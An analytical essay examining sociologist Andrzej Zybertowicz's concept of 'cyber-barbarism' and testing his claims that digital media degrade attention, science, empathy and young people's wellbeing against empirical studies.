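# Andrzej Zybertowicz on "cyber-barbarism" and the digital erosion of human capacities

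## What Zybertowicz means by cyber-barbarism and where he set it out

The Polish sociologist Andrzej Zybertowicz uses the term "cyber-barbarism" (in Polish, *cyberbarbarzyństwo*) for a decline in human capacities and manners that accompanies technical progress and is partly caused by it. In his account, cyber-barbarians own smartphones and may use them very well, but they are losing the ability to concentrate, to understand their own situation, and to read other people's feelings and live with others. He has blamed the digital revolution for this loss for more than a decade, and he now also blames artificial intelligence.

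Zybertowicz took his doctorate in Poznań under the historian and philosopher Jerzy Topolski, according to Magala's review *Im mądrzej, tym głupiej* ("The wiser, the more foolish", 2016). Magala, who attended the same doctoral classes, counts him among the sociologists of Toruń, a university city in northern Poland. Teologia Polityczna's notice for his book *Cyber kontra real* describes him as an academic teacher and an honorary ("social") adviser to Presidents Lech Kaczyński and Andrzej Duda, both from the national-conservative Law and Justice camp. He writes a column in the conservative weekly *Sieci* and calls himself a "Catholic agnostic". His audience is therefore largely on the Polish right, but he draws on a wider range of thinkers. Magala notes that he cites the anarchist anthropologist David Graeber with approval, and places his critique of the Enlightenment close to that of the Frankfurt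 School, the left-wing German tradition of Adorno and Horkheimer.

The term "cyber-barbarism" is thinly documented. Magala does not use it, and neither does Rosińska (2023) in *Wojna, której nie widać?* ("The war you can't see"), a long review of Zybertowicz's 2022 book. Zybertowicz himself writes of "degradation" and "blindness" instead in his essay on the century's technology, *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii*. It is hard to establish when and where he first used the term, so any exact definition has to be reconstructed from texts of known date in which he describes the same condition under other names.

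### The texts, from 2015 to 2026

The earliest of them is *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* ("Suicide of the Enlightenment?", 2015), a 522-page book that Zybertowicz wrote with four colleagues. According to its subtitle, it shows how neuroscience and new technologies lay waste to the human world. Magala draws two theses from it. The first is that the Enlightenment belief that more knowledge always makes lives better needs close inspection, because acting on it has already begun to turn out badly. The second is that a society needs religion, whether or not religion is true, to keep its mental balance and a minimum of decency. Zybertowicz fears two outcomes. In the milder one, the "suicide" of the title, people lose the ability to understand their own fate. In the harsher one, humanity perishes.

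The mechanism in the 2015 book is automation. Zybertowicz grants, following the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead and the economist Friedrich Hayek, that civilisation advances by letting people do things without thinking about them. But he worries that automated processes now displace ones that people used to control consciously, and that a networked computer is the first tool more powerful than its user. Magala contrasts him with the popular science writer Matt Ridley, who is delighted that millions of people cooperate to make a computer mouse although none of them could make one alone, a fact that alarms Zybertowicz. Both men accept that some automation is good, but they disagree about where to draw the line. Zybertowicz asks whether there are kinds of thinking, or of dealing with one another, that we must not automate.

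Magala is a friendly reviewer, which gives his reservations some weight. He finds the chapters on neuroscience weaker than the one on automation. He notes that Zybertowicz and his co-author Jan Waszewski lean mainly on arguments about human solidarity with animals and about moral tradition when they discuss whether marketing based on brain research could implant artificial needs in whole populations. He suspects that Zybertowicz sensed the weakness and turned to the digital revolution to make up for it. He also wanted far more on how Google's profiling sorts people into closed estates, each with its own picture of the world.

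In the 2015 book, Zybertowicz quotes the Catholic journalist Grzegorz Górny, who wrote that the apostles fished for souls with a rod and the printing press fished with a net, whereas electronic media change the water. The image anticipates much of what came later. Zybertowicz later called this water the infosphere, the whole environment of information in which people form their beliefs.

*Cyber kontra real* ("Cyber versus real", 2022) is a book-length conversation with Jarema Piekutowski, a sociologist who takes the role of the moderate enthusiast for technology. It covers work, the state, security and war, and supplies most of the vocabulary. In it, Zybertowicz calls techno-enthusiasm the most dangerous ideology in today's world. He defines it as an uncritical trust in technical development that also feeds stories discouraging sober criticism of that development. He also says that technologies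 have penetrated social life so deeply that they cause "cognitive-emotional degradation". Rosińska explains that as people talk and meet less, they become worse at reading emotions, which reduces their empathy and eventually makes it hard for them to work in a group. Zybertowicz argues that someone who lets others dull his mind also makes his moral instincts easier to manipulate.

The plainest statement of the idea comes from a lecture in the town of Skierniewice on 12 March 2025 and an interview connected with it. When the interviewer called AI an enormous advance of civilisation, Zybertowicz replied that it was a technological advance, one that makes new actions possible, and that the digital revolution as a whole had done human civilisation more harm than good. The source is a local news report, *Prof. Zybertowicz w Skierniewicach* (Wójcik-Brzezińska, 2025), which needs careful handling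 because it mixes quotation with paraphrase and contains errors. An editorial note wrongly says that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is not a Nobel laureate, when he shared the 2024 chemistry prize. The report also misspells the title of the 2022 book. Zybertowicz's distinction between technological and civilisational advance is more reliable than the rest, because it appears as a direct reply to a question and agrees with what he has written elsewhere.

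Zybertowicz's essay for Teologia Polityczna makes, if anything, a stronger claim. People expected digital communication to improve the flow of information, speed up science, reduce inequality and calm politics, he writes. He claims that the tools did exactly the reverse, and that they degraded the infosphere so far that civilisation can no longer properly recognise its own problems, let alone solve them.

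Zybertowicz repeated the idea in his 2026 columns in *Sieci*. On 6 September, he opened *Wszyscy głupi jesteśmy!* ("We are all stupid!") by complaining that the more chopped-up information we take in from the internet, the less we understand the world (Zybertowicz 2026). Three weeks later, *Cyfrowa dżuma* ("Digital plague"), written with Katarzyna Zybertowicz, compared the shock that poorly controlled AI might cause with the Black Death (Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz 2026). Over these eleven years, his subject has moved from brain science to social media to AI, but his complaint has hardly changed.

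### The definition, and the two worlds behind it

From these texts together, cyber-barbarism can be defined fairly exactly as the state of a society whose technical powers grow while its members' capacity for understanding, fellow-feeling and moral judgement shrinks, partly because of that growth. By this definition, a country that declined because it lost its schools in a war would not be cyber-barbarous, nor would one whose people lost these capacities for reasons unrelated to their technology.

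The "manners" in the definition come from his account of public argument. In the 2022 book, he says that platforms' algorithms favour brutal messages because platforms earn more the longer people look at a screen. In a passage that Krzysztof Kotowicz quotes in an admiring review for miedziowefakty.pl, Zybertowicz says the resulting polarisation ends with people accepting inhumane treatment of part of their own nation.

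Zybertowicz writes in the essay that the digital revolution is the first great upheaval in history that actively hinders people from recognising its nature, which would make the condition unusually hard to escape. He places errors of thought one level above other problems, because a society that cannot diagnose its problems cannot treat them. The claim has some merit, since a person with a failing memory is badly placed to keep a record of its failures. But it also lets anyone who holds it dismiss every critic as blinded. Zybertowicz partly guards against this by saying that institutions have lost the ability to diagnose the problem while a few individuals keep it, but he does not say how an outsider could tell those few from people who are merely pessimistic. The only way around this difficulty is to measure the capacities themselves, not how people feel about them.

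Zybertowicz distinguishes "cyber", the world that people run through digital systems, from "real", the world of bodies, places and face-to-face ties. In the 2022 book he says that "cyber destabilises real", meaning that what happens on the platforms unsettles streets, families and states. In the September column he explains the link most simply, arguing that time online is taken from other people, from nature and from one's own mind. This is true only if people would otherwise have spent those hours in these ways rather than, for example, watching television.

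The distinction between cyber and real is also less clear than the slogan suggests. In the book, Zybertowicz praises Poland's digital services and recalls Germans asking, after deadly floods, why they had no alerts like those the Polish authorities send out. A flood warning on a phone uses cyber means for a real purpose. The opposition therefore works best for asking whether a particular tool serves life in the physical world or draws people away from it, and rather badly for sorting things into two separate categories.

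The rulers of Cyber are the *CyberPanowie*, or cyber-lords. *Pan* is Polish for "lord" or "master", and also the everyday "Mr". Rosińska describes a narrow group that understands and controls the technology, facing a global mass of people who use it without understanding how it works. The first group sits behind a one-way mirror and knows enough about the second to steer it easily. She asks whether one can still speak of democracy in these conditions. The wording is hers, but the idea appears throughout the book, in which the heads of the big technology companies want to be gods and will feel like gods only once they have made people happy.

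Yet Zybertowicz also says that the makers of technology suffer from tunnel thinking: they design for a narrow purpose and do not see what their product will do to the world around it. He does not always distinguish between understanding how a system works and understanding what it does to people. Users lack the first kind of understanding, while makers have it, or at least more of it, but still lack the second. If cyber-barbarism is a failure to understand one's own situation, it affects the lords as well.

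Piekutowski's objections test the central distinction between technical and civilisational progress. He points to antibiotics, which revolutionised health care, and Teologia Polityczna, summing up the optimist's case, adds that world poverty is falling and democracy is spreading. Antibiotics are a poor counterexample because they aren't digital, and Zybertowicz's charge is against the digital revolution. The point about poverty is better. In the Skierniewice interview, Zybertowicz himself names medical diagnosis and more efficient energy transmission as good uses of AI. His verdict of "more harm than good" therefore requires weighing harms against gains, but he lists harms without giving a way to compare the two. The verdict may be right, but for now it is an experienced observer's judgement, and its factual claims have to be checked one at a time.

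### What the word does not cover

Zybertowicz distinguishes cyber-barbarism from ordinary ignorance at the start of his September column. He means what the internet has done to human understanding, including our understanding of ourselves, and what AI is doing to it now. He contrasts this with the ignorance philosophers have long described, which exists because reality is too rich for us and each discovery uncovers further mysteries. A medieval peasant who knew nothing of bacteria was ignorant in this older sense. Cyber-barbarism is a loss, so the concept implies that human understanding was once better, which is a historical claim that can be checked.

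Cyber-barbarism as reconstructed here could exist even on a law-abiding and polite internet, if people there still met less, thought in fragments and let machines decide for them. The word suggests hackers, fraud and abuse, but Zybertowicz treats online cruelty as a symptom.

A closer parallel is the *homo barbarus* of the culture scholar Wojciech Józef Burszta. *Homo barbarus w świecie algorytmów* (Burszta, 2016) describes a barbarian who uses a universal technology to spread what is not universal, including nativism, nationalism, separatism and many kinds of fundamentalism. He lives in a digital tribe that an algorithm has sealed off from strangers, and from there he wages a permanent culture war, of which online hate is a sign.

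Both men blame algorithms, and both think that more information has brought less wisdom, but they explain the decline differently. Burszta borrows the hypothesis of "backward progress" from the French writer Régis Debray, who holds that each leap forward in equipment brings a leap back in mentality. Debray's example is that early in the twentieth century some people predicted that cars would make city dwellers stop walking and that their legs would waste away. City dwellers did stop walking, but then they took up running fanatically. Here technology provokes a revival of something old, whereas Zybertowicz thinks that a faculty withers when people stop using it. The joggers are an awkward case for him because they avoided the predicted decay by noticing the loss and making up for it, though he could answer that people can monitor their legs more easily than their judgement.

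The two also disagree about the remedy. Burszta's barbarian fights in the name of tradition and a moral majority that feels besieged. Zybertowicz looks for help in tradition, above all Christianity, and in conscience, which he treats as the resource for what he calls a reconquest on behalf of the real. Some of the people Burszta would call barbarians might see themselves as defenders against the barbarism Zybertowicz describes.

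### The programmer who cannot finish a book

A programmer who writes excellent code but cannot get through a long book could be an example of cyber-barbarism, which combines technical ability with a weakened general capacity. Her trouble with long books is not enough to show this, however. She may be dyslexic or may never have liked reading, in which case she has not lost a capacity and digital technology is not the cause. She would fit much better if she read novels at fifteen but found at thirty, after years of feeds and notifications, that she no longer could.

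Even then, it would be strange to call her a "barbarian". Zybertowicz writes mostly about a civilisation and its institutions, and he sets no threshold at which a single person qualifies. He also gives more weight to conversation, empathy and moral sense than to reading stamina, and she may have plenty of all three. She is better described as a possible case of a trend. Whether that trend exists depends on how many people have changed in the same way and whether their devices caused the change.

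## The claim that digital media weaken attention and thinking

Zybertowicz explains the decline with an argument spread across several texts. Put together, it has five premises, most of them from *Cyber kontra real*. The page numbers below are those Rosińska gives for her quotations.

1. Platforms earn money by maximising the time people spend in front of a screen. On page 173 Zybertowicz names Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Google, and blames this business model for much of the growth in polarisation.
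2. Their algorithms therefore favour exciting content, much of it false. On page 196 he says that they promote brutal messages and verbal knockouts. In the Skierniewice lecture, as Wójcik-Brzezińska reports it, he added that the exciting material is often untrue.
3. Fragmented content lowers attention and understanding. In his column of 6 September 2026, Zybertowicz calls TikTok the master of chopping information up.
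4. Weaker thinking makes people's moral instincts easier to manipulate. On page 277 he says that the internet has turned out to be a barrier to knowledge, and that cognitive decline has led to moral decline.
5. A society weakened in this way cannot diagnose what is happening to it. Zybertowicz makes this claim in his Teologia Polityczna essay, and on page 271 of the book he applies it to the West before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

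The first two premises are about what companies do, and both could be true even if users' thinking had not declined. The argument depends mostly on the third. If fragmented content does not harm attention or understanding, there is no weakened thinking to exploit and no weakened society to misdiagnose itself.

The business model is hardly in dispute. Microsoft Canada's *Attention spans* (2015), a marketing report for advertisers, opens its summary with a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that human attention is becoming the truly scarce commodity. It says that people who use several screens at once are worse at filtering out distractions, which means "more opportunities to hijack attention".

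The step from screen time to exciting content is reasonable too, but the step to false content requires that false stories be more exciting than true ones on average. That is plausible, since people who invent stories can make them as thrilling as they like. But it does not follow from the business model, because a platform that sells advertising has just as much reason to promote a thrilling story that is true.

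### The goldfish figure

Wójcik-Brzezińska's report of the lecture also contains the claim that, according to research, people today can focus for an average of 8 seconds, one second less than a goldfish. The claim is not in quotation marks, so it is unclear whether Zybertowicz made it or the reporter added it.

The figure became famous through the same Microsoft Canada report. One page gives the average human attention span as 12 seconds in 2000 and 8 seconds in 2013, compared with 9 seconds for a goldfish, and credits the numbers to a company called Statistic Brain. They did not come from Microsoft's own research, which consisted of an online survey with games for 2,000 Canadians and brain recordings of 112 people. McGinty (2017) reports in *Is Your Attention Span Shorter Than a Goldfish’s?* that Statistic Brain listed the US National Library of Medicine and the Associated Press among its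 sources, but that neither could find the numbers and the company did not reply to questions. American University's *The Myth of the Shrinking Attention Span* (2025) describes a later search for supporting studies, which also found none.

The figure is not valid, and it is unclear what it could measure. Gemma Briggs, a psychologist at the Open University, told the BBC that an "average attention span" is pretty meaningless because attention depends so much on the task. The comparison with goldfish is also misleading, since goldfish learn well enough that scientists use them to study memory.

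Microsoft's own results support Zybertowicz slightly more than the number it borrowed does. When the researchers divided respondents into thirds by their performance in the games, 25% of early adopters of new technology reached the top third for sustained attention, compared with 35% of late adopters. But this may be because people who bore easily buy new gadgets sooner. The survey also found no significant link between age and sustained attention, which counts against the view that growing up online weakens it.

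### Whether people have lost the ability to concentrate

If people were losing the ability to concentrate, their scores should have fallen on tests that psychologists have used for decades. One is the d2 test, first published in 1962. It shows lines of d's and p's with small dashes above or below them, and people have 20 seconds per line to cross out every d with exactly two dashes. Their concentration score is the number of correct marks minus the number of wrong ones.

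Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2023), in *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?*, compared earlier and later d2 test results from 287 samples, covering 21,291 people in 32 countries between 1990 and 2021. (The Flynn effect is the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next.) Adults' concentration had improved slightly, with the year of testing accounting for about 5% of the variation between samples. This gain disappeared when the researchers used a method less sensitive to outlying samples, and also when they looked only at German-speaking countries. Children's concentration did not change significantly, but they made more errors in later years. Andrzejewski and colleagues interpret this as a more impulsive way of taking tests, though the finding is based on a few dozen samples and did not hold in the German-speaking ones.

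This is fairly good evidence against a large general loss of capacity up to 2021. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of the internet, because the researchers measured internet use as the share of a country's population that had been online in the past three months. Someone who checks the weather therefore counts the same as someone who scrolls for six hours a day. The d2 test also lasts only about ten minutes, and the people taking it have been asked to concentrate.

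Other research looks at how people behave when nobody has asked them to concentrate. *How to recover your shrinking attention span* (Scientific American, May 2026) reports two decades of work by the psychologist Gloria Mark, who tracks how office workers use their computers. In the mid-2000s they spent about two and a half minutes on a screen task before switching to another. This fell to about 75 seconds by the 2010s and about 47 seconds by the early 2020s. Mark counts a move between two documents as a switch, so some of the fall may reflect changes in office work. But she also finds that people interrupt themselves about as often as others interrupt them, and often do so more when outside interruptions decrease. People who switch rapidly make more errors and take longer over each task.

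Zybertowicz's third premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about habits than about lost faculties. He could reply that the difference matters little in practice, because members of parliament who can concentrate but never do will govern no better than members who can't. That is fair, but if the problem is a habit, people should be able to break it, perhaps quickly.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

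Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned one group to start at once and the other to wait two weeks and serve as a control.

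Castelo and colleagues measured attention with a five-minute task in which people press a key when they see a picture of a city and hold back when they see a mountain. Nine in ten pictures show cities, so it is easy to drift into pressing every time. The first group improved during its two weeks offline while the waiting group did not, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. The waiting group then improved when it went offline. The average gain across both groups was 0.23 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to reversing ten years of age-related decline.

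Only 119 of the 467 participants (25.5%) kept the block active for at least ten of the fourteen days. The researchers included people who failed to comply, which probably makes the estimate conservative. But they excluded those who dropped out before the final round, and the people who stayed had better attention to begin with. Most participants (83%) were already keen to use their phones less, and all of them knew that the study was about smartphones and well-being. Expectations can easily bias answers about mood but are less likely to improve accuracy on the task with cities and mountains, though a hopeful participant may try harder.

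The trial also supports Zybertowicz's view that time online displaces other people and nature. Participants reported spending more time with others, outdoors and exercising during the block, and less time watching television and other media. But these changes did not explain the gain in attention. Castelo and colleagues suggest that removing a constant source of distraction may let people practise focusing on one thing.

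This is the best evidence here for the third premise, but it supports only part of it. The trial blocked everything from maps to TikTok, so it cannot show that fragmented content causes the harm. The effect was also modest, and two weeks of partial compliance were enough to produce it, which does not look much like the degradation of a civilisation. Neither the d2 test nor the picture task measures understanding, such as knowing why prices are rising. Zybertowicz's main complaint is that people understand the world less, and to test it researchers would have to follow what people know and how well they reason about public affairs as their media habits change.

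### Moral instincts and the war in Ukraine

None of these experiments measured moral judgement either, so the fourth premise rests on reasoning alone. Someone who does not stop to think is plausibly easier to inflame, but good concentration is not much of a defence, because propagandists in the twentieth century also won over newspaper readers and radio listeners, some of them highly educated. The premise is also hard to reconcile with Zybertowicz's own remedy. He describes conscience as a small diagnostic device in the mind that warns us when we are doing wrong, and he hopes that people can reawaken it (pp. 311–312). If moral instincts are as easy to manipulate as he says, it is unclear why conscience should be reliable.

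His example for the fifth premise is the West's failure to read Russia's intentions and stop Vladimir Putin before 2022. He says a "structurally poisoned" infosphere was one reason the West could not see the situation clearly. Individuals who did see it could not build a consensus, because political communication had given way to the rule of media and memes. As a result, governments could not find the will to act boldly. Rosińska connects this with his stories about politicians so overloaded by the internet that they cannot take in what experts tell them.

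But Zybertowicz also gives two other causes: Russian agents and corruption, and economic interests. He does not say how much each contributed, and a government that depended on Russian gas had a motive to look away however well its ministers could concentrate. American and British officials read the signs correctly and warned publicly of an invasion for weeks, while French and German officials were more doubtful, though people in all four countries used the same platforms. Leaders also ignored such warnings long before the internet, as Stalin did in 1941. The poisoned infosphere may well have made agreement harder, but this example does not show that it did.

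### How the critic can know

Zybertowicz exempts a few individuals from the general loss of judgement, but even they would need some way to check their diagnosis. He is more cautious in *Ideologia liberalna wpadła w pułapkę utopijności*, an undated interview in which he and Domarecki discuss whether liberal democracy is in crisis or in its twilight. He fears that researchers lack the tools to decide, and says he knows of no tested model for distinguishing a crisis a system can handle from one that breaks it apart. Without such a model, it is hard to see how he can be confident, as he is in the essay, that a whole civilisation has lost the ability to recognise its problems.

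A second difficulty comes from the interview, where Zybertowicz says that many people, perhaps most, lack either the genetic makeup or the social environment to think on several levels and reflect on themselves. He adds that most people in most eras probably found the world incomprehensible. If so, the digital revolution cannot have taken this kind of understanding from them. He could answer that the revolution took it from the institutions and elites who used to do such thinking for everyone, and that claim could at least be tested.

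Surveys suggest that people overestimate the harm from digital technology, whereas a society blind to that harm should underestimate it. Castelo and colleagues cite polling in which half of American smartphone users, and four in five of those under 30, worry that they use their phones too much. According to King's College London's *Are attention spans really collapsing?*, half of the British public believes the eight-second claim. On this point, at least, people imagine more damage than researchers can find. The Castelo trial also counts against the fifth premise, because university scientists measured an effect of phones on attention and a scientific journal published it. Stronger evidence that phones harm attention makes it harder to maintain that institutions can no longer detect such harm.

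Zybertowicz could instead defend a weaker claim, that societies see the problem but cannot agree to act on it. This fits his comments on Ukraine, in which he accepts that individuals saw clearly. If democracies passed and enforced rules that cost the platforms money, that would count against this claim. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate, may be an example, though he could fairly question how much difference it has made.

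### Whether science is degrading

Zybertowicz thinks that science, the institution a society relies on most to diagnose its problems, is also in decline. In the Skierniewice interview he said that the digital revolution is already degrading it, and that research in *Nature* shows the number of breakthrough discoveries has been falling for 50 years. He appears to mean *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023), which analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

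They measured disruption with the CD index, which looks at how later work cites a paper. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the work it built on. The formula is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and its predecessors, and R the number that cite only the predecessors. Suppose that six later papers cite only the new one, two cite both, and two cite only the older work. The index is then (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. It runs from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that displaces it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

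Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. But Park and colleagues found that the absolute number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant, and that their share shrank because the total grew. On this evidence, Zybertowicz is wrong to say that the number of breakthroughs is falling.

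The study is even weaker evidence that digital media caused the decline. It was steepest in the earliest decades, long before the web, and the data end in 2010, before TikTok existed. Park and colleagues link the decline to scientists and inventors drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. Search engines cannot explain a fall that began in the 1940s, even if they now narrow that range by sending everybody to the same papers. Zybertowicz's own explanation is only partly digital. Besides information overload, he blames *punktoza*, the race for points in the system that evaluates Polish academics, and such a system does not require digital technology.

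The decline itself may not be real. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that a paper with no recorded references has no known predecessors, so B and R are both zero and a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. They found that a software bug had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the published charts of the distribution, although the averages included them. In a similar database, 97% of the papers with the maximum score had no recorded references. When Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 such papers by hand, 93 contained references. These faulty records make up a smaller share of the data in later years, which lowers the average. Without the maximum scores, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks substantially for patents.

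*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) goes further and finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. Zybertowicz's account would lead one to expect nearly the opposite. The dispute is not over, because Park and colleagues also found that titles used a less varied vocabulary and that verbs of discovery had given way to verbs of improvement. Bad reference data cannot explain either change. Holst and colleagues published their correction about thirteen months after the original paper, and they could find the error only because Park's team had made its data and code public.

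## The claim that smartphones harm young people and social bonds

Zybertowicz believes that digital media damage people's ties with one another as well as their thinking, and that the young suffer most. He argues that time online crowds out time with other people, and that empathy fades as a result. In his column of 6 September 2026, he adds that social media are fraudulently named because they actually dehumanise. He also argues that phones, TikTok and games seize children's attention and push out family, school and national culture.

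Smartphone use can weaken a young person's ties to family and national culture without weakening friendships. A girl who messages her classmates all evening, for example, may grow distant from her parents and read fewer Polish books but keep all her friends.

### Capture

The second claim comes mainly from the Skierniewice lecture. According to Wójcik-Brzezińska, Zybertowicz said that young people now build their identities from global subcultures and commercial models. Borrowing from the national poet Adam Mickiewicz, he asked whether "the song" would come through intact. In Mickiewicz's poem *Konrad Wallenrod*, however, folk song survives the fires and robbers that destroy everything else.

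His harshest lines also come from this local report, which is not reliable enough to establish his exact words. Wójcik-Brzezińska reports him saying that children are no longer people but a product of corporate behavioural engineering, and that algorithms turn them into "digital zombies". She writes that he proved this with data on falling cognitive skills, but she gives none of the data. She also reports a more sober remark, that children work, without leaving their phones, for a business they know nothing about. This is easier to defend, because platforms do sell children's attention to advertisers, and a ten-year-old can hardly agree to that meaningfully.

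Polish children spend nearly five hours a day in front of screens, according to a June 2026 report called "Internet dzieci" ("Children's internet"), cited in Telepolis.pl's *Pokolenie pochylonych głów. Prawie 5 godzin przed ekranem każdego dnia* (2026). Magdalena Bigaj, whose foundation worked on the report, says that most children reach for the phone on waking to open TikTok or YouTube, according to PCh24.pl's *Zanim wstaną z łóżka, sięgają po telefon. Niepokojące dane o dzieciach* (2026). In the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie* (the statement of reasons for its school phone law), the Polish government cites a survey in which 71% of young respondents said they felt addicted to their phones.

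People can feel addicted without having a diagnosable addiction, and the number of hours they spend on their phones does not show which activities the phone replaced. Some of those five hours must have replaced television, which also brought foreign and commercial culture into Polish homes. To test the claim about national culture, researchers would need to know what children of the same age read, sang and talked about with their grandparents twenty years ago.

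### Whether people are losing empathy

The displacement claim is easier to test because it depends on three steps: time online reduces time with other people, less time with others makes people worse at reading emotions, and this lowers their empathy.

The first step has some support. Adults in the trial by Castelo and colleagues saw more of other people once they were offline, and this shift explained part of the improvement in their well-being. Twenge, Spitzberg and Campbell's *Less in-person social interaction with peers among U.S. adolescents in the 21st century and links to loneliness* (2019) reports that American school-leavers bound for college spent about an hour a day less with others in person in 2016 than in the late 1980s. But within any one generation, teenagers who used social media more also saw their friends more, because sociable people do more of both. Twenge and her colleagues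 conclude that displacement happens to a whole generation at once, because when everyone's evenings move online, there are fewer gatherings for anyone to go to. That is plausible, though a comparison of generations cannot separate the effect of phones from that of other changes, such as how much freedom parents give their children.

Uhls and colleagues (2014) came closest to testing the second step, in *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills with nonverbal emotion cues*. They compared 51 children who went to a camp without screens with 54 from the same school who carried on as usual. Before and after the five days, both groups named the emotions in 48 photographs of faces. The campers' average number of errors fell from about 14 to 9, and the other children's from about 12 to 10. The campers started worse, so they had more room to improve, and they also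 spent the five days in constant company. Zybertowicz could fairly say that screens displace such company. The experiment is small and shows at most that practice helps. A skill that returns within a week also can't have declined very far.

The last step, the claim that phones destroy empathy, fits the evidence poorly. Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing reported in 2011 that American students' scores on empathy questionnaires had fallen since 1979, and many writers blamed the internet. Konrath and colleagues (2023) extended the series in *Empathy Trends in American Youth Between 1979 and 2018* and found that empathy had been rising again since 2008, as smartphones spread. These questionnaires record how people describe themselves, and young people may have learned to describe themselves more kindly. But anyone who holds the claim still has to explain why scores on the best-known measure of empathy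 rose.

### Depression as an illness of loneliness

In *Cyber kontra real*, Zybertowicz treats depression as a disease of civilisation. Rosińska reads him as saying that depression is an illness of loneliness, and that digital technology, above all social media, produces this loneliness artificially. Her example is the dating app Tinder, which she thinks encourages "fast food" relationships. Such apps bring people together briefly and keep up an endless illusion of choice, so their users keep returning to loneliness.

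In the passage she quotes from page 118, Zybertowicz blames the individualism that modern capitalism spread, and an epidemic of feeling lost that he connects with high mobility and the breakdown of the family. He adds that the West now prescribes more of the same, in the form of "hyperindividualism" and diversity as an idol. The passage does not mention phones, and all of these causes except perhaps the last are much older than the smartphone. If they caused most of the harm, Poland would still have many lonely people even if nobody there had a phone.

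Families break up and people move away over decades, which may explain why a society is lonely but not why its teenagers would become much lonelier within six years. *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (Twenge et al., 2021) used an international school survey of about a million 15- and 16-year-olds and found that loneliness at school rose in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018. Loneliness was higher where and when more pupils had smartphones. This is only a correlation across countries and years, but a sudden and nearly worldwide rise fits a new device better than it fits the decline of the Polish family.

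The causes may also multiply each other's effects. A phone might do little harm to a child with two attentive parents and many friends nearby, but a lot to one who has just moved to a new town after their parents' divorce. If so, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the loneliness the phone causes, and Zybertowicz would be right to name all the causes together. But he would then have to give up the simpler story in which technology produces the loneliness.

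### Haidt, Odgers and the size of the effect

The best-known version of this argument outside Poland is *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. He argues that smartphones and social media "rewired" childhood between about 2010 and 2015 by reducing sleep and time with friends, fragmenting attention and causing addiction, and that this caused the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers, particularly girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents' phone use, replied in *Nature* with *The great rewiring: is social media really behind an epidemic of teenage mental illness?* (2024). She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects as large as Haidt suggests and had found either no effects or small and mixed ones. She argued that studies following the same young people over time suggested that those who already had problems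 used the platforms more, or differently.

Researchers disagree partly about which numbers to use. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so this is a correlation of at most about 0.06. Haidt objects that the analysis combines boys with girls and television with Instagram. For girls and social media alone, he puts the correlation with poor mental health at 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain about 2 to 4% of the variation. Both estimates can be right because they measure different things. Even the higher one leaves nearly all the variation in girls' mental health unexplained, though a correlation of that size could still matter across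 millions of girls. Neither correlation shows whether technology use makes teenagers unhappy or is a response to unhappiness.

Experiments can answer that, at least for adults. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid Americans to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and compared them with people who left for only the first week. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Those who stayed away for the full six weeks felt happier and less anxious or depressed, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Either effect would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram effect came mostly from women under 25, which is consistent with Haidt's view of who is most at risk, though this finding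 comes from an exploratory analysis.

Haidt's best reply is that such trials remove one person from a network that everybody else stays in. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) avoided this problem in *Social Media and Mental Health* by studying Facebook, which opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. They compared students at 775 colleges before and after it arrived and found that mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is among the better evidence that social media harm a whole community, but it concerns students with desktop computers, before smartphones and TikTok.

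On this evidence, social media probably do make some young people unhappier, but the average effect is small. That average can hide large differences between users. In *Jak odbudować odporność młodych w warunkach rewolucji cyfrowej*, a Polish essay on young people's resilience, Burdziej (2026) sees a new line of social inequality. Skilled users use technology for their own ends, whereas for those with few skills and other troubles, heavy use may go with losing the skills they still have. The headline of Zybertowicz's September column makes a similar point, that a revolution meant to level people's chances strengthens old divisions. This claim is better and more testable than the one about children in general.

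### Banishment

Rosińska's main practical objection is that Zybertowicz pays too little attention to what happens when a single teenager is taken off social media. She compares this to banishment, because his friends now arrange their lives there. A parent who accepted everything in *Cyber kontra real* and acted on it could leave her son lonelier.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American students how much they would want to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many apparently used the platforms because other students did.

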